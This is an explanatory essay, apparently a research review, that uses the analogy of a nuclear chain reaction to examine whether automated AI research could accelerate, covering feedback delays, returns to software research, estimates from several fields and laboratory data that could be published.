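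Two models can therefore have the same sequence of falling doubling times even though only one reaches infinity in finite time. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years. Suppose instead that every loop takes two years, but successive loops multiply speed by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time within each loop also falls, from two years to one year, six months and then three months, but speed is finite at every date.

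Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a minimum generation time and each loop gives a constant percentage gain, growth would speed up for a while and then settle into a faster exponential.

That exponential could still be extremely fast. Suppose the first loop takes six months, each loop is 10% shorter than the last, and each multiplies capability by 1.5. If loops can keep shrinking without limit, capability becomes infinite after five years. If loops can't take less than a month, capability grows about 57,000-fold in those five years and is then growing about 130-fold a year. Ord's result makes infinite capability less plausible, but it doesn't imply that progress would be slow. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, meaning a decade of progress every year, could be dangerous.

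### Delay and the growth rate

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a threshold with a feedback delay. The threshold is a recursive reproduction number, R_AI, of 1, above which a small gain in AI research ability grows over successive development cycles. The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity.

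The model follows a small gain on top of the progress that would have happened anyway. Research becomes harder as capability advances, which erodes the gain at some rate h. Feedback adds to it, but in proportion to its size one development cycle earlier. If the gain grows at a rate s, then

s = h(R_AI × e^(−sτ) − 1)

The growth rate s passes smoothly through zero when R_AI equals 1, so it is only slightly positive when R_AI is slightly above 1. Burtsev concludes that a system that has just become supercritical may be hard to distinguish from one that is merely accelerating, much as the two piles above were hard to tell apart after ten seconds.

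More researchers or computing power can raise h, and with it the growth rate s of a supercritical system. But s must stay below ln(R_AI)/τ, because it can be positive only if R_AI × e^(−sτ) is greater than 1. This means a gain can't grow by more than a factor of R_AI in one development cycle.

With R_AI at 1.5 and τ at six months, which Burtsev considers a plausible delay, the limit is 0.405/0.5, or 0.81 per year. The gain can then grow at most 2.25-fold a year, and it takes at least ten months to double. It would grow far more slowly at the initial pace of research in Burtsev's reference scenario, which would reach human-level AI in 24 years without feedback. That pace corresponds to an h of 1/12 per year, so with an R_AI of 1.5 the gain grows by about 4% a year and takes about 18 years to double.

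Shortening the cycle raises the limit much more than increasing R_AI does. If R_AI doubles to 3, the gain can grow ninefold a year. If R_AI stays at 1.5 but the cycle falls to one month, the gain can grow about 130-fold a year.

These figures describe a lead on a logarithmic scale of research cost. When the lead doubles, a twofold cost saving becomes fourfold, and when it doubles again, sixteenfold. So if the lead grows exponentially, cost efficiency grows faster than exponentially, although the fixed delay prevents it from becoming infinite at a finite date. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so the model shows how delay matters but doesn't predict the speed of AI progress.

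### Whether AI has delayed neutrons

The obvious AI counterparts to delayed neutrons are improvements that have to wait for a training run or a new factory. Ord's examples of improvement loops vary widely in length. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months. Building new chip factories takes years, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades.

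Delayed neutrons kept the Chicago pile controllable only because the prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone. Slow loops in AI progress, such as building chip factories, would keep growth manageable in the same way only if the fast loops could not sustain themselves. An agent that has improved its scaffold can start improving it again without waiting for a new factory. If fast loops like this one can sustain themselves, the slow loops only add to growth.

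The total multiplication factor is not enough to predict the speed of growth, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that each improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements through a one-week software loop and 0.6 through a six-month training loop. The total is 1.2, so progress is supercritical, although the software loop would die out by itself. Improvements then become a little over twice as frequent each year. If the split is instead 1.05 through software and 0.15 through training, the total is still 1.2, but improvements become about 42 times as frequent each year. Even if training runs stopped, the software loop alone would produce about 13-fold growth.

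Ord doubts that the fastest loops could keep going by themselves. Scaffolding is a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and an agent that kept redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably run out of useful improvements quickly. If so, training runs may set the pace of AI progress much as delayed neutrons set the pace in the pile.

Even then, the margin need not be as narrow as it is in a uranium pile. If a share d of the feedback is slow, the fast part sustains itself only once k reaches 1/(1 − d). In uranium, d is 0.65%, so k must reach about 1.0065. If half of the feedback in AI research had to pass through training runs, k would have to reach 2. The slow share is probably much larger in AI than in uranium, which would leave a wider range of k in which progress sustains itself at the pace of the slow loops.

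Slow loops could also restrain fast ones by limiting their supplies. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of chips could make each software improvement less productive, which would lower the fast loop's own multiplication factor. Delayed neutrons don't restrain prompt neutrons in this way, because prompt neutrons cause fissions without consuming anything the emitters supply.

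Nuclear decay fixes the delay in a uranium pile, but AI developers can change how long each generation of models takes. They shorten that time by finding faster ways to train models, and lengthen it by testing a model for longer before using it in research. Ord suggests that policymakers might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

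## Returns to software research as the AI multiplication factor

Besides a generation time, the analogy needs an AI counterpart of k. The usual candidate is r, the return to software research, which comes from an economic model of how researchers turn effort into ideas. Like k, r has a threshold at 1, but crossing it has a different effect.

### From research effort to better software

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. There, A is the efficiency of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train a system that matches the language model GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold.

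If L is the number of researchers, then in suitable units of time

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is the return to adding researchers at one time. It is usually below 1 because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies progress by only 1.41. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per year:

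growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, software that has become four times as efficient improves half as fast in percentage terms.

Software efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers (L) keeps growing. Doubling L multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β, so the two effects cancel after λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, so after the staff doubles, software efficiency can double 1.2 times before its growth falls back to the old rate. Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions are equivalent if effort has been growing exponentially, because cumulative effort then doubles whenever current effort does.

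### Handing the research to AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

rate of improvement in A = (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives

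growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since λ is greater than β exactly when r is greater than 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It also equals 1 at the threshold, but elsewhere it is a different number from λ/β.)

For example, let β be 0.5 and let the first doubling of A take 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

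| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.933 | 6.4 months | 90 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.072 | 22.4 months | 167 months |

Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient. For the first few years, the three cases are hard to tell apart by eye. After five years, A has grown about 59-fold with λ at 0.6, 32-fold at 0.5 and 21-fold at 0.4. The gap then widens enormously. With λ at 0.6, even infinitely many doublings take only 179 months in total, so A becomes infinite just before the 15-year mark. By then it has grown about 31,000-fold with λ at 0.5 and 1,500-fold with λ at 0.4. (The infinity depends on instant feedback, which real development cycles don't have.)

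The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter, but not how much shorter. If λ is 1 and β is 0.833, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, rather than 0.933 times. Forethought points out that duplicated effort among AI researchers would bring both fast and slow cases closer to a steady exponential. In a pile with a k of 1.2, by contrast, the neutron population always grows by 20% per generation.

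### Feedback without acceleration

Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. It starts with one AI that writes a paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. Suppose each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last. The two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and then four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress keeps slowing even though the number of AIs doubles each time.

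If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Doublings speed up only if this factor is below two, because the workforce doubles each time.

Both cases have a positive feedback loop, so the loop alone isn't enough for acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a system that reinvests a tenth of its output. If 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, 2 units go back in and the inputs grow by 1%. If 400 units of input yield 40 of output, the inputs still grow by 1%. Growth speeds up only if doubling the inputs more than doubles output, for instance to 80, which makes the inputs grow by 2%. The same note puts r for AI software at around 1, so it is far from obvious which case applies.

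In the fizzling case, each generation of AIs still improves on the last, as Good's machines would, but no explosion follows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that, in general, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the feedback loops overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas. One of their loops is economic, with higher output paying for more research. Cunningham and colleagues also object to Good by name that self-improvement need not be explosive, and add that a bottleneck in the loop could prevent an explosion too.

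### More copies or better researchers

The step L = C × A counts only the progress that comes from running more copies of the same AI researcher. Ord therefore says the model describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

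*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also disputes this step. If more copies can always make up for a lack of ability, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. With λ at 0.5, the equation implies that a hundred times as many mediocre researchers make ten times as much progress, however many there already are. The paper's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

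The model is too cautious if AI researchers also become more able, and too optimistic if extra copies soon stop helping. Forethought gets around this by defining one doubling of software to include any gain in ability that raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation unchanged, but A is then no longer just the computing power saved on a fixed task, which is what most of the data measure.

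### What lies below each threshold

The main difference between r and the pile's k is their effect below 1. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but AI software keeps improving when r is below 1, though at a falling growth rate. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises.

Growth below the threshold can be large. In the example with r at 0.8, software becomes 1,024 times as efficient in 14 years without any increase in computing power. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give roughly a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. Forethought calls this a fizzle, but estimates that it is roughly comparable to a year of present-day AI progress, including hardware growth.

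The difference arises because software improvements last, whereas a neutron that causes a fission is used up and must be replaced for the chain to continue. If all AI research stopped tomorrow, the existing software would be as good as before. An r of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, which in a pile requires a constant k above 1. An r below 1 is more like a pile in which k stays above 1 but keeps falling towards it.

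Following a single gain gives a closer match to k than following the overall level of software. Suppose a lucky discovery makes software 10% more efficient at a time when it is doubling every 12 months. This puts the project a little over a month and a half ahead of schedule, and in the model it stays that far ahead forever. But the same lead in time is a smaller lead in efficiency when progress is slower. With r at 0.8, growth is half as fast after ten doublings, so the 10% lead has shrunk to about 5%. With r at 1 it is still 10%, and with r at 1.2 it has grown to about 21%.

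A percentage lead therefore fades when r is below 1 and grows when r is above 1, much as a neutron chain reaction does when k is below or above 1. The analogy works for the head start that one improvement gives, but not for AI progress as a whole, which can continue even when r is below 1.

### Adding up the paths

The standard model has a single route from better software to more research. Cunningham and colleagues generalise it by drawing AI research as a network of arrows, each with an elasticity (the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input). They multiply the elasticities along each path from software efficiency, A, to its own rate of improvement, then add the products. The sum is the total elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when software becomes 1% more efficient.

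The basic network has two paths. In the direct path, existing software affects how hard the next improvement is to find. This path has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.5 if β is 0.5. The other path runs through AI capability. If 1% better software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%, this path has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total elasticity is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

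The threshold is again 1, because the growth rate increases only if the rate of improvement rises by more than 1% for each 1% rise in A. Growth slows below this threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call growth above it self-sustaining acceleration, which they define with outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, held fixed. This condition excludes acceleration that comes from buying more chips, which a company could achieve even with a weak feedback loop. The researchers also allow elasticities to change over time, so self-sustaining acceleration may not last.

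In the standard model, 1% better software gives 1% more AI researchers, who speed up research by λ%. The total elasticity is therefore (1 − β) + λ, the same exponent Ord derives, and it exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

When AI does only part of the research, r alone can mislead. Let m be the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. The condition is then

(1 − β) + λm > 1

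Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × m > 1, or r × m > 1

If AI does all the research on fixed computing power, m is 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. But if human labour or experiments limit research, a 1% improvement in software might raise research effort by only 0.5%, which lowers m to 0.5. An r of 1.2 would then give a product of 0.6, below the threshold of 1. m could also be greater than 1 if better software made each AI researcher more capable as well as reducing the computing power needed to run it.

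### Burtsev's reproduction number

The recursive reproduction number in Burtsev's model of delayed feedback has the same structure:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. R_AI is the product of a and χ divided by σ, the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. The feedback outweighs the growing difficulty when R_AI is above 1. If a is 0.8, χ is 0.75 and σ is 0.5, R_AI is 1.2. If slow reviews cut χ to 0.5, R_AI would fall to 0.8.

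Burtsev notes that a laboratory with many human researchers can have a high χ if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system can still have a low χ if its results fail evaluation or are never used in a successor.

Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale. If ability is the logarithm of A, then σ corresponds to β and χa to λm. R_AI therefore equals r × m, which reduces to r when AI does all the research in the standard model. The table below compares the three quantities for the earlier example, with β at 0.5.

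| Quantity | Formula in the standard model | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total elasticity | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| R_AI | χa/σ = λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

All three measures cross 1 at the same point, but they can differ elsewhere. A total elasticity of 1.1 and an r of 1.2 can describe the same system, so comparing estimates of the two directly is a mistake. R_AI is the most similar to k, because it concerns whether a single small gain grows or fades.

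### More speed at the same R_AI

Adding uranium to a pile raises k, but in Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or computing power doesn't raise R_AI. Faster research produces gains sooner but also uses up the easy improvements sooner. The feedback and the growing difficulty both increase in proportion to the pace of research, so their ratio stays the same.

The standard model gives the same result. Computing power appears in the growth rate only as the factor C^λ, which multiplies the pace at every level of A but leaves the exponent unchanged. If λ is 0.4, doubling computing power makes progress 1.32 times as fast, so ten doublings of A take 127 months instead of 167. But each doubling still takes 1.072 times as long as the one before. Adding computing power this way is more like shortening the generation time of a pile than making the pile bigger.

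With about 4.8 times the original computing power, the project with r at 0.8 would finish its ten doublings in 90 months, the same time as the project with r at 1.2. The total time would not show which project was above the threshold, but the lengths of successive doublings would, since they grow when r is 0.8 and shrink when r is 1.2. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that R_AI is above 1.

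Feedback can also speed up progress considerably even when R_AI stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R_AI never reaches 1, yet human-level AI arrives after about 21 years instead of 24, and AI reaches a higher, superhuman threshold after 74 years instead of 96.

More resources can still change R_AI if they remove a bottleneck. If AI proposes more experiments than a laboratory has the chips to run, adding chips raises χ because more of the AI's ideas reach the next system. Hiring people to check the AI's work could also raise χ. But if AI produces results faster than anyone can check them, χ may fall, so a laboratory could lower its R_AI by speeding up its research.

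## What estimates of the returns to AI research show

Fermi could track the approach to criticality with a counter, but researchers have to infer r, the return to software research, from how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Most of their central estimates for software lie between about 0.8 and 4, and few of the uncertainty ranges exclude the threshold of 1.

### Dividing two growth rates

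In the standard model, when software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times it doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing one growth rate by the other:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If software efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Each growth rate in this formula is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

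The method fails when growth isn't steady. If a field stopped hiring, its software would keep improving for years, and dividing software growth by zero growth in effort would give an infinite r whatever the true value. In general, the ratio is too high when software growth is slowing and too low when it is speeding up.

### Chess engines and four other fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, checked this shortcut against the chess engine Stockfish, which has unusually good records. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on a shared platform, and derived software efficiency from the engine's chess ratings. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

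They then fitted the full model to 255 data points from 2013 to 2024, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network to evaluate positions. This gave an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio was almost three times as high, which put it above the threshold of 1. Even the better estimate is little more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't firmly place chess below the threshold.

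Effort and progress are statistically linked in the chess data, though developers may also run more tests when they expect progress. Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25 for the productivity of the US economy, but there they could not rule out that the usual measure of research effort had no effect.

For four other fields, they had only one average rate of software progress each. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field, and started from very broad assumptions under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. The data narrowed the range considerably:

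| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

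Only the range for logic solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, lies entirely above 1, and it has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of the two-year doubling time, so they inferred it from another paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance. They also warn that a single growth rate per field isn't enough to test whether the model fits, and the ranges are meaningful only if it does.

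*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, nonetheless uses a return of 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought gives the most weight to the computer vision estimate, because the other fields have less in common with the most advanced AI. It also makes a rough estimate that r is 4 for algorithms of all kinds, but advises particular caution about this figure. The estimate compares the median efficiency gain on large problems, 28% a year, with the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year.

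Forethought then adjusts its estimate of r upward twice. Data on training efficiency mostly leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or running it faster, and counting these could raise r by up to a factor of two. The data also leave out new abilities, and counting those could plausibly double r again. Forethought's best guess is therefore an r of about 1 to 4.

A third adjustment lowers the estimate rather than raising it. The historical gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of them may have depended on that growth. Forethought therefore reduces its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. All three adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold.

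### Language models and OpenAI's growth

The table does not include language modelling, the basis of the systems most likely to automate AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, filled this gap in two ways. They first measured effort by counting research papers. Their central estimate for language models was above 1 and higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the uncertainties were large and the ranges for the three fields overlapped.

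Their second method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its computing grew at a rate of about 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold a year). They estimated that roughly two-thirds of its research money went on computing, and weighted the two growth rates accordingly. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year. This gives

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

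r ≈ 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96

The weights have little effect on r. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share of spending between 0.59 and 0.75, and r changes only from 0.99 to 0.93 across that range. The rate of software progress matters far more and is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho estimates it at about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. With the same growth in effort, tenfold progress implies an r of 2.0, twofold implies 0.6, and fiftyfold implies 3.4.

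The tenfold figure may apply only to recent years, in which case it should be compared with growth in effort over the same years. Ho also suggests that estimates of r may be too high, because much of the measured progress may come from using a few older innovations at a larger scale rather than from researchers finding new ones. Ho therefore came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely, despite the higher rate of progress, but did not rule it out.

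Measures of effort have a different bias. OpenAI's models depend on work done elsewhere, including residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that language researchers adopted from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies. Including academic research would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r.

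All of these estimates cover periods when computing power was growing. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model of research on a fixed stock of chips, the effective return falls by two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1. But the evidence on how much chips limit research is inconclusive, including the evidence in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

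### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments are the best next step. Historically, staff, chips and training data all grew together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. An experimenter could change one and hold the others fixed.

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing how many software improvements each group finds. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a shortage of chips would matter less. A third would measure the gains from better training data separately from those due to better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most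 of the gains came from data, although they note that AI might learn to improve data as well.

Such experiments have limits. Few organisations have enough chips for the training runs needed to test whether an innovation works at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill also accept that researchers might interpret the results with a flawed model. The standard model, for example, puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts almost instant progress if their number rises fast enough. In reality, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

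### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues go beyond r and estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, r × m. They split m, the response of research effort to better software, into two factors, so progress accelerates by itself if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

One estimate of r assumes that software efficiency is growing threefold a year. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

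Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across existing models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (2.718). They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute. They define capability as e raised to the power of the score, so the third factor, an elasticity, is 6.5.

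The remaining factor, x, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. The condition becomes

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.154

If r is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as software efficiency to keep progress at a steady rate. Gaining a point takes about 15% more efficiency, so the threshold is reached when each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

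To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude, in a survey published with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

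x = ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken an uplift of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

### Why the 9% could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The engineers assessed their own gains, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold uplift would lower the figure to about 4% per point. The engineers were also describing only their own tasks, and human labour is just one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, which would lower the figure to 3% per point.

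However, they think the gain per point has been rising and expect it to keep rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points can hide such a trend. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the fourfold uplift, the recent gain would be ln 4/8, or 17% per point, which is already above the threshold.

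The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still grows threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left such compute out of their calculation because they don't know how much laboratories spend on it and think the amount is probably still small. If total effort were growing tenfold a year and software efficiency threefold, the threshold would rise to about 32%.

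The calculation also assumes steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues don't expect to continue if AI begins to speed up research substantially. The method would then become less reliable just as its answer became more important. Their conclusion that progress is not yet accelerating by itself is reasonable on these figures, but it depends heavily on inputs that only the laboratories can measure well.

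### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and feasibly share. These are the main requests:

| Unknown quantity | Public evidence | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Uncertain compute estimates for models since 2024 | Training compute of new models, including post-training, and efficiency at several scales |
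| Human research effort | Total staff numbers | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
| Computing power for experiments | Rough estimates of its share of all research compute | Spending on experiments, by research area and over time |
| AI research labour | Almost none | Spending on running AI for research, by area and over time |
| Total research spending | Estimates for a few companies, with no trend over time | Annual totals, with an index of research prices |
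| Effect of better AI on research | Surveys and benchmarks | Randomised trials with more and less capable models, and results of autonomous AI on real training problems |

They would also like direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. A company could test how well extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips by randomly assigning researchers and chips to different teams. Because this would be expensive, they suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

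Burtsev, whose paper is also from September 2026, does not estimate the reproduction number R_AI from data. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure over several development cycles both how much AI's gains add to later research and how quickly further progress gets harder.

### Compared with Fermi's k

Estimates of r are far less precise than Fermi's k of 1.0006. Forethought's range for r on fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2, is more than a thousand times as wide as the gap between 1.0006 and the 0.9994 in Yudkowsky's example.

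Part of the reason is that a pile's period near criticality is very sensitive to its distance from the threshold, so even a rough measurement of the period gives a precise k. By the period formula, a 10% error in timing the pile's two-minute period changes the calculated k by only about 0.00005. But r is calculated by dividing one growth rate by another, so a 10% error in the growth rate of software efficiency changes r by 10%, or about 0.1 if r is close to 1. Fermi could also move a single rod, keep everything else the same and measure again.

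Forecasting AI requires knowing whether r is closer to 0.5 or to 2. Suppose AI takes over all software research, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. In the standard model with r at 0.5, software is 13 times as efficient after a year. With r at 2 and instant feedback, it becomes infinitely efficient in less than three and a half months. Forecasting doesn't require Fermi's precision, though. In the same model with β at 0.5 and r at 1.0006, the hundredth doubling would be only about 2% shorter than the first.

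Estimates on both sides of 1 do not mean that r is probably about 1, or that the two outcomes are equally likely. The 0.96 from OpenAI's growth and the 1 in the September calibration both depend on the assumption that software efficiency triples every year, so they don't confirm each other. The value of r may also change before AI can do all the research. Forethought expects it to fall eventually, as software approaches physical limits, but doesn't know how far away those limits are.

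Timing successive doublings after full automation would soon distinguish the two cases. With r at 0.5, the second doubling would take two months and the third four. With r at 2, they would take about three weeks and two weeks. But by the end of that third doubling, software would already be eight times as efficient, and in the model its efficiency would become infinite less than six weeks later.

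## Whether one number can describe the returns to AI research

Better data would narrow the estimates of r only if the returns to AI research have a single value to estimate. In a uranium pile, k has a single value because a neutron's effect does not depend on which fission released it, and each generation uses so little fuel that the pile is almost unchanged for the next. Fermi's first run consumed less than a trillionth of the uranium-235. The pile's materials and their arrangement therefore determine k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and k stays the same until the materials or arrangement change.

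AI research is less uniform because it combines inputs as different as researchers and chips, and because each discovery changes what is left to discover. Since r averages over these differences, a value estimated from past data is a good guide to automated research only if the mix of inputs and remaining discoveries stays much the same.

### Researchers and chips

In the standard model, when AI takes over research, more AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. This elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

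An elasticity of 1 separates two very different outcomes. Suppose that C units of computing power and L researchers matter equally, and that both start at 1. Then

elasticity of 0.5: research effort = 2CL / (C + L)

elasticity of 2: research effort = (√C + √L)² / 4

With C fixed at 1, a hundred researchers produce an effort of 1.98 in the first case and about 30 in the second. A million researchers still produce less than 2 in the first case, but about 250,000 in the second.

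If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as usual. If it is exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's share, so with a share of one third, an r of 1.2 becomes 0.4. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI.

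Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so a company may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They therefore made a second estimate, measuring computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

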